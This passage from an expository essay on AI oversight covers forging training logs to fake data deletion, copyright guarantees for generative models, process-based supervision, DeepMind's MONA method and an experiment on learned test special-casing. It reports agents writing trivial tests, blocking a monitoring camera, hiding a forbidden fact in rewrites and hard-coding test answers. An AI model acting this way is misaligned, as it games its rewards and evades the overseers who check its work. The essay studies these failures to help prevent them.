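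They also tried forging individual steps for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each step that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one that best reproduced the step. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting parameters differed from the originals by about one part in a million. When they drew from only 1,000 images instead of all 60,000, the error was still below one in ten thousand.

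They conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure the developer used, in a form outsiders can audit. They compare this to differential privacy, which is also a property of an algorithm rather than of its results.

The small example shows what a definition based on the procedure can do. Suppose that training takes one step and uses two different records chosen at random. The table gives the probability of each final value of *w*:

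| Procedure | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on 2, 3, 5 and 6, then keep the model | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Retrain on 2, 3 and 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only that *w* is 0.40 can't tell which procedure the developer followed. But the rows differ, so keeping the model is not equivalent to retraining. Some definitions therefore require a deletion procedure to produce the same distribution of models as retraining would. Thudi and colleagues reply that where substitutes exist, a developer could choose batches unevenly to make the distributions match. An auditor would still have to check how the developer chose the batches.

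### How hard is it to fake a training log?

The verifier needs to know how an error of one part in a million compares with honest error. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and software may change the order from one run to the next. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences for several kinds of network and found that the errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets her tolerance at the level of honest error would catch these forgeries.

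If she has the original hardware and software, she may be able to demand no error at all. Suliman and colleagues cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods can't meet that standard, though a better method might. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues find that infinitely many batches may have exactly the right gradient, but most are useless to a forger because they contain impossible records, such as images with negative pixel values. They conjecture that finding a valid batch may be computationally infeasible.

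Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare substitutes are. They start with batches of one record and consider every possible record whose gradient is within a tolerance τ of the deleted record's gradient. They prove that the volume of this set is at most

> *C* × τ<sup>(*d* − *r*)/2</sup>.

Here *d* is the number of dimensions of a record, such as the number of pixels in an image, and *r* is the largest number of independent directions in which a record can change with little effect on the gradient. *C* depends on the data and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. If *d* − *r* is 10, reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by a factor of 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion.

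The proof assumes that the loss function is smooth and that its gradient's sensitivity to changes in a record doesn't vary too abruptly. The records must lie in a bounded, convex region, and τ must be below a certain threshold. *r* must also be smaller than *d*, so that at every point in the region some change to the record noticeably affects the gradient. Under further assumptions about the data distribution, Dixit and colleagues show that a record drawn at random is very unlikely to be a substitute.

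This is less reassuring for large records and large batches. *C* contains a factor of 24<sup>*d*</sup>, so the bound may be uninformative for detailed images unless the tolerance is tiny. In a batch of 1,000, each record contributes only a thousandth of the average gradient, so if the developer replaces one record, its substitute's gradient can be off by 1,000 times the tolerance. Dixit and colleagues' bound loosens accordingly, which fits the earlier finding that larger batches are easier to forge.

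A dishonest developer also doesn't need to draw records at random. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, she can find substitutes by solving equations. They expect such records to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. But this doesn't follow from their bound, because even a very small set can contain ordinary-looking records. The substitutes always include near-copies of the deleted record. If the tolerance is loose enough, a developer could slightly alter one blood-pressure reading and present the file as another patient's.

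To catch this, an auditor would have to ask where the file came from. Thudi and colleagues make a similar point about cryptographic proofs of computation, which can establish what data a developer used but can't rule out that she chose it to imitate a deleted record. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a proposed system for proving that a deletion took place, includes defences against two published forging methods, though other methods might still work. One of the two searches random batches, and the other replaces each deleted record with its nearest neighbour of the same class.

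These replies weaken the claim that logs are worthless as evidence. With a tight tolerance and records of known origin, a log could make a false claim of deletion hard to sustain. But the replies don't make a definition based on the final parameters work, because in the small example the developer could still have reached 0.4 with or without the 6.

### Copying and independent creation

American copyright law allows independent creation, as in the example of the two poets in *Feist*. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, explains that a plaintiff who alleges copying must prove that the works are substantially similar and that the defendant had *access* to the original, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it. A court can judge similarity by comparing the texts, but access is a fact about the defendant's history.

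Two people can write the same text independently because the subject and form limit what they can write. If a hundred people write a two-line birthday verse that rhymes "day" with "May", some of the verses may well match. A language model also assigns some probability to texts that weren't in its training data. For a whole novel, that probability is so small that a match is overwhelming evidence of copying, but a matching short verse may not be.

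Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned the idea of access into a mathematical comparison. For each protected work *c*, let safe<sub>*c*</sub> be a model that had no access to *c* in training. A model *p* is *k-near access-free* if, for every protected work *c*, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

> *p*(*y* given *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × safe<sub>*c*</sub>(*y* given *x*).

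Suppose safe<sub>*c*</sub> produces something similar to *c* with probability one in a billion, and *k* is 3. Then *p* does so with probability at most eight in a billion.

Vyas and colleagues also give a way to build such models. The developer divides the training data in two, with no work in both halves, and trains a model on each half. Each protected work is therefore missing from at least one model's training data. To answer a prompt, the developer takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible output and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

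In two illustrative cases for one prompt, the model that never saw *c* gives *c* a probability of one in a billion. For every other output the first model might produce, the second gives at least as high a probability.

| How often the model that saw *c* repeats it | Output | Model that saw *c* | Model that did not | Smaller value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | *c* | 0.9 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | about 10<sup>−8</sup> |
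| Usually | Anything else | 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.1 | almost 1 |
| Always | *c* | 1 | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1 |
| Always | Anything else | 0 | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |

The method works well if the first model usually repeats *c*, but if it always does, the comparison eliminates every other output, and rescaling turns a one-in-a-billion chance of *c* into a certainty. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, because *k* can vary with the prompt. Here *k* is about 30, and 2<sup>30</sup> is about a billion, so the guarantee permits any probability up to 1.

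Cohen proves that this can happen to every work with distinctive ideas in a dataset, even if the prompt describes only those ideas. In one of his examples, a prompt for rhyming advice about getting through life could return Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* word for word. He calls a training method *tainted* if it lets users obtain protected text this way without knowing any of that text.

Requiring the same *k* for every prompt doesn't solve the problem, because a user can send many prompts. Suppose the safe model outputs random bits, while *p* stores a book and returns the next *k* bits of it on request. Each reply has probability 1 under *p* and 2<sup>−*k*</sup> under the safe model, so the ratio is exactly 2<sup>*k*</sup> and *p* satisfies the definition. With *k* = 100, a user can recover a book of a million bits with 10,000 prompts.

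Cohen built these models to make a point about the definition, and he accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. He also reports some evidence that the protection can fail in real image generators. In an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, a target picture's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, or 13.64% when the attackers generated many images and kept the closest match. Prompts designed for the attack raised these figures to 8.52% and 77.36%. The attackers tested a modified version of the protection method, so the results don't show exactly how the original would perform.

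Lawyers and computer scientists have also questioned whether the comparison fits the law. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that you can't defend copying a work from the plaintiff by saying you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, and argues that a user whose output matches a work in the training data did have access to it, through the model. He thinks near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs less likely.

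Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that comparisons of this kind are too strict, because they restrict the use of material that anyone may copy, such as ideas and works whose copyright has expired, and too lenient, because they miss protected passages that appear in several training documents. For example, a model trained without a novel may still have been trained on reviews that quote it at length.

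### Clean rooms

Cohen's alternative borrows from a reverse-engineering practice called a clean room. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does, but never shows them the original. If the two products are similar, the company can show that the engineers worked independently.

His definition uses a hypothetical clean room for each protected work *c*, in which the developer removes *c* and everything derived from it from the training data and retrains the model. A user is *β-blameless* if, for every protected work *c* in the data, she would produce something substantially similar to *c* with probability at most β when using the model retrained without it. The same limit applies to protected works with no connection to the data. A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if, for every β-blameless user, the probability of copying any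 protected work when using the real model is at most κ.

The definition covers everything the user does, so a user can't get around it by asking for a book in small pieces. It doesn't protect a user who pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, because that user would have copied the poem in the clean room too and so isn't blameless.

Differential privacy provides one way to meet the definition. It requires a dataset in which at most one item derives from any protected work, so that clearing the room for *c* removes at most one item. ε-differentially private training then lets the probability of copying *c* rise by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. Adding up the risks for all *N* protected works in the data gives

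> κ = (e<sup>ε</sup> × *N* + 1) × β.

With ε = 5 and *N* = 200,000, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one-in-ten chance of copying, which would require a β of about three in a billion. Cohen's illustration gives a β of one in a million, but it seems to leave out the factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. If so, the toast is near the limit of what the theorem can cover, and a professional novelist would need much stronger protection.

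Cohen acknowledges practical problems. He thinks a suitable dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, while one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless". Nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. He therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the developer pays for copying if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can establish this by examining the data.

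### Comparing with a history that never happened

These definitions of privacy, unlearning and copying all compare what happened with what would have happened if the respondent's true answer had been different, or if the developer had trained without the deleted record or the protected book. An overseer with a complete recording of events may still be unable to judge whether such a requirement was met, because she also needs to know what the same procedure would have done in other circumstances.

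Developers can check in several ways how different training data would have changed a model. A mathematical proof of differential privacy covers every neighbouring dataset at once, so nobody has to train on each one. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains without the data to be removed, which takes another training run. Vyas and colleagues' method needs only two training runs to cover every protected work, because each model is trained on one half of the data and serves as the alternative for works in the other half.

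All of these require access to the training procedure, and the last two also require the data and enough computing power to retrain the model. A regulator who receives only the finished model has none of them.

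## How can a model be trained on its steps instead of its results?

A developer controls how a model is trained, unlike a regulator who receives only the finished model. The developer can therefore use process supervision, which means giving feedback on the model's steps. Researchers use the term for two different ideas.

One idea is to score every step. A model that solves an equation in six lines gets six scores, whereas *outcome supervision* would give it one score for the answer. The other idea is to keep results out of the score. A manager does this if she marks a business plan before anyone carries it out and doesn't change the mark afterwards, even if she gives the whole plan a single mark.

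A developer can adopt either idea without the other:

| | Results affect the score | Results do not affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole attempt | Run the finished code and count the tests it passes | Mark the complete plan before anyone acts on it |
| A score for each step | Continue from each line and see whether the answer comes out right | Check whether each line follows from the ones before |

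A common way to label steps without paying people to do it is to have a model continue from each line many times. A line gets a good score if the continuations can reach the correct answer, so each line's score still comes from results. As *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* points out, the score can also be wrong, because a model may recover from a mistake in the line.

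A grader who scores a step sees that step and the ones before it, but not how the model produced them, so she is applying an output specification to a smaller output. For the answer as a whole, a rule about the steps is a history specification, because it can reject a correct answer that came from a bad step.

### Ought's case for process

Ought, a research organisation, combined the two ideas in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). In its terms, a process-based system consists of steps that people can understand and supervise directly. A developer builds an outcome-based system by adjusting all the parts together to improve the final result. Most systems fall somewhere in between, and Ought described several ways to build the same product:

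| Product | Outcome-based | In between | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Adjust everything until users rate the results highly | Design the process by hand, but fit a few weights to user ratings | Break "is this page trustworthy?" into smaller questions and train a model on each |
| Question answering | Train one network to turn questions into answers | Keep separate stages, but learn whichever search queries lead to highly rated answers | Train separate models to write queries, extract passages and summarise them, each on human examples or feedback |
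| Business adviser | Reward decisions by the returns they bring | Imitate human decisions, but use predicted returns to choose between those that look equally good | Imitate decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand |

One of Ought's arguments is that some tasks produce results too late to train on. A developer can measure within half an hour whether a message persuaded someone, but she would have to wait decades to score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. If she can train only on results, her systems will improve at persuasion much sooner than at long-range forecasting.

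People already trust some work before they see its results. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. But engineers learn what a module does partly by testing it, so it is hard to avoid relying on results altogether.

The other argument is about safety. A developer usually can't write down everything she wants, so she rewards something measurable that stands in for it. A capable system may be able to raise the measurement more easily by tampering with a sensor than by doing the job. If the reward doesn't depend on results, tampering with their measurement doesn't raise it, although the system could still mislead whoever scores its steps.

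Both arguments depend on breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. For example, Ought suggests finding out whether iron supplements would help someone by clarifying the question, searching for studies, checking each study's population and design, discarding the weak studies and summarising the rest. Ought concedes that this process is far from great. A model that followed it perfectly would still miss anything the designer forgot to include.

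Ought also expected strong pressure to abandon such designs, because a developer can almost always improve a chosen measure by adjusting all the components together. After enough of these adjustments, the components no longer do the separate jobs she gave them. Ought suggested that a process-based system could include an evaluator that rejects such changes. A commenter on the post asked why the people running the system would keep an evaluator that was limiting their results. He or she thought process-based designs might succeed by costing less instead, because many products could share one general-purpose vision model.

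Another commenter on the post doubted that process-based systems remain easier to understand as they grow. Knowing which result a system was optimised for, and in which environment, might help someone predict its failures better than reading thousands of lines of human-written code would. If so, supervisors might do more good by describing the desired result more carefully.

This is a good objection to the assumption that a system is readable if its parts are. But knowing the objective helps most when conditions resemble training. It also doesn't show which unintended way of scoring well the system has found, which was the danger Ought had in mind.

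### Feedback on the method itself

People sometimes object to a method without finding anything wrong with the answer. Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, calls such an objection *process-level feedback* and argues that some faults can only be corrected this way. For instance, if a system has learned to manipulate its evaluators, they will tend to approve of its answers. To correct it, they would have to identify the manipulative reasoning and tell the system that reasoning of this kind is wrong.

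Demski wants every part of the system to be open to such feedback. Suppose one part produces the answers, while another receives the criticism and corrects the first. Nobody corrects the second part, which might misinterpret the criticism.

The system also has to generalise, since nobody can examine every possible way of reasoning. Demski points out that ordinary probabilistic learning does this poorly. For example, a learner might give each of four hypotheses a probability of 25%. Two of them, A1 and A2, begin with the same bad idea. The overseer examines A1 and rules it out. The learner then scales up the other three so that they add up to 100%, which raises A2 to 33%, even though the overseer wanted its probability to fall.

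Demski sketches a design that might generalise better, but lists serious obstacles. People can't give this feedback without good tools for seeing inside a model, and a system that already reasons badly may reinterpret the feedback to suit itself. Experiments so far have mostly scored steps that people can see, such as lines of written reasoning.

### Early experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained versions of a language model to solve primary-school word problems. Some versions learned from human-written solutions or from labels on individual steps, and others only from whether the final answer was right. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a correct final answer contained a mistake in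 its reasoning.

Training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on steps, and needed fewer labels. But sound reasoning required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback. The best results reduced the final-answer error rate from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

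Uesato and colleagues found that some reward models' judgements agreed more closely with human labels on steps than with final-answer labels, even though the models were trained only on whether the final answer was right. A model that must predict from a half-finished solution whether the answer will be right can do so by noticing mistakes.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, then had each choose the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers. They counted only final answers, so they have no figure for faulty reasoning to compare with DeepMind's.

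OpenAI said in its summary of this work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiments didn't test this, because the researchers trained only the reward models and didn't change the model that wrote the solutions.

### Step-level reward models in 2025 and 2026

Human labels on steps are expensive, so some developers use continuations instead, as in the table at the start of this section, and others have a stronger model label the steps. Many recent reward models also write a critique before scoring each step, whereas older ones produced only a number.

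*Inducing Process Supervision* (2026) trains judges without step labels, rewarding them only for their verdict on the final answer. Each judge reasons about a solution and labels its steps before giving that verdict. In one example, a solution claims that 0 raised to a huge power is 1. While working out its verdict, an untrained model detects that the solution has confused this with raising a number to the power 0. Training rewards such checking when it leads to a correct verdict.

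The paper tests judges on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first faulty step in a mathematical solution, or for confirmation that there isn't one. The score combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions:

| Judge | Source of labels in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion parameters | Human labels on steps | 56.5 |
| Model with 72 billion parameters | Continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
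| GPT-5.4-Instruct, only prompted | None for this purpose | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | None for this purpose | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after training | 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, only prompted | None for this purpose | 87.9 |

These judges differ in size and age as well as in their labels, so the table can't show which labels are best. The before-and-after comparison for the small Qwen model is more informative, but a fairer test of labels used another version of that model, which scored 61.7 after training on continuations and 77.7 after training on verdicts.

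The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. Let *D* be whether a solution is correct, *Y* the true labels of its steps, *Z* the judge's written reasoning and *R* the judge's internal representation of the solution before it starts reasoning. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share of wrong verdicts. Then

> information about *Y* in *Z* ≥ *H*(*D* given *R*) − *H*(*P*<sub>e</sub>) − *H*(*D* given *Y* and *R*).

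Here *H*(*P*<sub>e</sub>) is the uncertainty of an event with probability *P*<sub>e</sub>, and the left side is the information that *Z* adds to *R*. Suppose the judge initially considers the solution equally likely to be correct or incorrect, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After reasoning, the judge is wrong 10% of the time, so *H*(*P*<sub>e</sub>) is about 0.47. If the step labels fully determine whether the solution is correct, the last term is 0, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. On agent tasks, the step labels leave more uncertainty about whether the solution is correct, so the last term is larger and the guarantee is weaker.

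The inequality doesn't show that the judge can find the mistake. If the step labels determine whether a solution is correct, then knowing only that the solution contains an error already gives information about the labels. One model in the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at giving verdicts, while its score for locating errors peaked early and then fell.

Better judgement of steps also did little to help choose answers. When picking the best of eight attempts at a problem, the Qwen3-4B-Thinking model chose correctly 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. All these models were judging other systems' solutions, so the results don't show that a model trained on outcomes will itself take good steps.

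### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Even perfect labels on steps may not stop an agent from planning towards a bad result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If an agent does something harmless at step one that makes cheating possible at step two, training reinforces both steps.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to break this link in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if she understood it. It is multi-step if it takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough by itself.

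Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the situation at step *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* the agent's action and *r* the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise

> *r*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*) + the expected sum of γ<sup>*j*−*i*</sup> × *r*(*s<sub>j</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*) over all later steps *j*,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's approval:

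> *r*<sup>I</sup>(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*).

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer thinks worthwhile.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and its own tests decide the second reward. Some illustrative numbers show the difference, with γ equal to 1:

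| Tests the agent writes | Reward for correct tests | Overseer's approval | Reward for the program | Ordinary total for writing these tests | MONA total for writing these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Trivial | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The overseer slightly prefers varied tests. Under ordinary training, her preference is too weak to outweigh the reward from having an easier program to write afterwards, so the agent earns the most by writing trivial tests. Under MONA, the same preference is enough to favour varied tests, because the reward for the program counts only towards the step of writing it. The agent still learns to code from that reward.

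Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval term *r*<sup>A</sup> equals the expected future reward under the best possible strategy, MONA can find that strategy by looking only one step ahead. If *r*<sup>A</sup> instead equals the reward an expert would get from that point on, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results are about measured reward, though, and MONA is meant for cases where that measurement is faulty.

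### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on incentives as a theorem. They draw a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and each situation leads to a reward that counts towards the agent's objective. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all these situations and rewards. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. According to the theorem, the agent has a control incentive over these two and the situation its action directly produces, but not over any later situation or reward.

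The agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so it may gain by making a bad action look good to her, but it gains nothing by arranging for her to be fooled later.

The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained model may behave differently. It may have acquired a habit of cheating before this training began. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent could take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step also looked good in the short term. The diagram treats each action as a separate decision, but one set of parameters produces them all, so training on the program could, as a side effect, change how the model writes tests.

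### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried the example of tests and programs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. They trained it on 649 short programming problems and evaluated it on 500 others. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then the code.

Another language model scored each test 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. By design, the scores did not depend on whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code.

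Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for training to improve it by telling it in the prompts that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They ran each method ten times with the same rewards, varying only whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes. In one problem, the code had to capitalise the first and last letters of every word. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences in its tests.

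After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Sorting the list would have taken eight more characters and reduced the agent's reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent repeated one test and wrote code that always returned the same value. The MONA agent used Python's built-in sorting function.

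Across the ten runs, the ordinary agents earned more reward in training, but the MONA agents did better on the researchers' own tests, which neither group had seen. The rater could not penalise poor coverage in either case, so the difference is good evidence that credit from the later reward caused the cheating.

MONA still left some pressure towards easy tests, because a complicated test is more likely to contain an error that the rater could mark down. For example, the MONA agent misspelled "Hello" in one expected output. In these runs, the pressure wasn't strong enough to produce the same cheating. The task was also artificial, with only two steps and a model instructed to perform badly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that those instructions probably affected what the agent explored and learned.

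The researchers studied longer tasks in a small grid world, where an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. If the agent blocked the camera, it could push in a second box and earn extra reward. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, while MONA taught it to push in only one box. The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and the training removed the cheating. MONA therefore changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping agents from discovering the trick.

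### When approval depends on results

In a third experiment, an agent had to rewrite loan applications to leave out a fact it wasn't supposed to use, then decide each case from its own rewrite. Because the fact would have helped it score well, ordinary training taught it to hide the information in its rewrites, while MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval. They gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, had it decide the case, and used its score as approval for the rewriting. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but the smuggling returned because a rewrite that steered the copy towards the profitable decision now earned approval immediately.

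One-step training is therefore not enough if results re-enter through the approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | What the agent might still exploit |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step | Her errors about this step |
| She predicts how useful the step will be to the agent, without seeing what it does next | Her errors about this step |
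| She asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't tell her about |
| She finishes the task, in reality or a simulator, and looks at the result | Its ability to nudge her into completing a hack |
| She lets the agent finish in a simulator and looks at the result | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| She lets the agent finish in reality and uses the final reward | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

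They expect the second method will often be the right choice. The first is more restrictive because the overseer approves only of steps that she could build on herself. With the prediction market, results can affect the training unintentionally. For example, traders might notice the smuggled fact in a loan application and correctly forecast a high score without ever saying why.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this range in the grid world, first confirming the original contrast from DeepMind's released data. By the end of ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

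In the original experiment, the approval came from a calculation of the ideal strategy, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced that calculation with two learned classifiers. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent showed no cheating but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

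That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath acknowledges that longer training might have taught the agent to do the task or brought the cheating back. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether approval from a learned model is safe. Repeating it at full length with several runs per setting would be a much better test.

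### What one-step training leaves out

MONA doesn't address cheating within a single step. In the test-writing task, the agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output from a list. It would earn its whole reward at the coding step without preparing for it in the earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They say cheating within one step is often easier to detect than cheating across several steps, but call this a pragmatic argument.

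Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, examines how much can happen inside a step. He discusses an earlier version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who says he got it mainly from Christiano. In this version, an AI system thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes an action. People sometimes evaluate the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal. The system might think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose an email. This still counts as process supervision, even though the overseer judges only the email.

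On this view, each proposal is the output of a hidden process, even though the list of proposals itself looks like a process. Byrnes thinks Ought's version differs because Ought also tries to limit how much hidden computation happens between readable steps.

Byrnes agrees that the scheme solves one problem. Suppose a system gains a little influence over people without anyone noticing, and this improves its results. Ordinary training would reinforce the behaviour, and the system could gradually become bolder, but this can't happen if training never rewards real-world consequences.

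But the scheme still rewards good thinking within each step. Byrnes expects that thinking to include making plans, inventing strategies and working out what the auditors want to hear. A system that acquired harmful long-term goals some other way could use the same abilities to pursue them, starting with a proposal that looks innocent.

The method also limits performance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now called Move 37, that top players at first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had great difficulty finding it, because an overseer wouldn't have approved. In Go this would be only a disadvantage, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling action might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

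For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and advised them to try more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them all. They developed the method mainly for systems that people can no longer supervise by looking for bad behaviour.

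Byrnes thinks those systems would lose the most from this kind of supervision. He suspects that a highly capable AI supervised this way might be unable to do anything significant, though he bases this on his own expectations about how such systems will work and says it may not apply to language models. The disagreement depends largely on how often an overseer can recognise a useful step before seeing where it leads. She can do this when the step is writing a test that covers an unusual case, but the world's best Go players couldn't do it for Move 37.

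## If every rewarded output is good, does it matter how it was made?

How a model produces its outputs can matter even if an overseer judges results perfectly and training never rewards a bad one. In experiments, models trained only on honest solutions learned to cheat, and models trained only on lists of numbers learned to give harmful answers. In both cases, training passed on something that filtering the outputs had not removed.

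### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

In 2025, researchers tried to make a model cheat by training it only on examples that ended in honest answers. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and simple programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, the wrong test might give 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails this test. To pass it, the model has to *special-case* the code, for instance by adding a line that returns 20 for that input. The researchers counted any special-casing as a hack.

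The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers gave the model a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that come before the problem. It told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, or it wouldn't be rewarded. The model hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept only honest ones, using another language model as the judge. They also read many of the solutions themselves and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
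3. They deleted the system prompt from the examples.
4. They trained GPT-4o-mini on what remained, including the reasoning it had written before each program.
5. They tested it on new problems of the same kind, with and without the system prompt.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. The researchers also trained models with the prompt left in, and on examples that were all hacks:

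| Training examples | Hacking after training with the prompt left in | Hacking after training with the prompt deleted |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Less than before training | More than before training |
| All hacks | Slightly more than with honest examples and no prompt | The most of all |

The researchers stressed that honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. A commenter on their write-up thought this comparison was misleading because ordinary training kept the prompt, so the model could learn to hack only when told to. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why honest examples increased hacking at all.

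### What the filter left in

The filter checked the programs, but training also reinforced the reasoning that came before them. Half of the reasoning texts in the final dataset mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the reasoning identified the wrong answer and discussed adding a condition to get around it, but the model then wrote a correct program. The filter passed this example because the program was honest, so training made the whole text more likely, including the part about getting around the test.

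Many of the texts looked harmless. Of ten that the researchers picked at random, they considered two very suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

Another commenter suggested that the filter had selected for hacking-related thoughts. On some problems a hack is hardly possible, so a model inclined to hack can only talk about it. If the filter removes problems where hacking is easy, the remaining examples may teach the model to think about hacking without showing it many cases where it could hack but doesn't.

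The researchers replied that they had drawn ten solutions per problem, so they could often find an honest one even where hacks were common. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. If each attempt at a problem has a 90% chance of being a hack and the attempts are independent, all ten will be hacks about 35% of the time. The commenter also asked whether the dataset contained only one honest solution per problem or every one found. If it contained every one, problems with many hacks would still contribute fewer examples than others.

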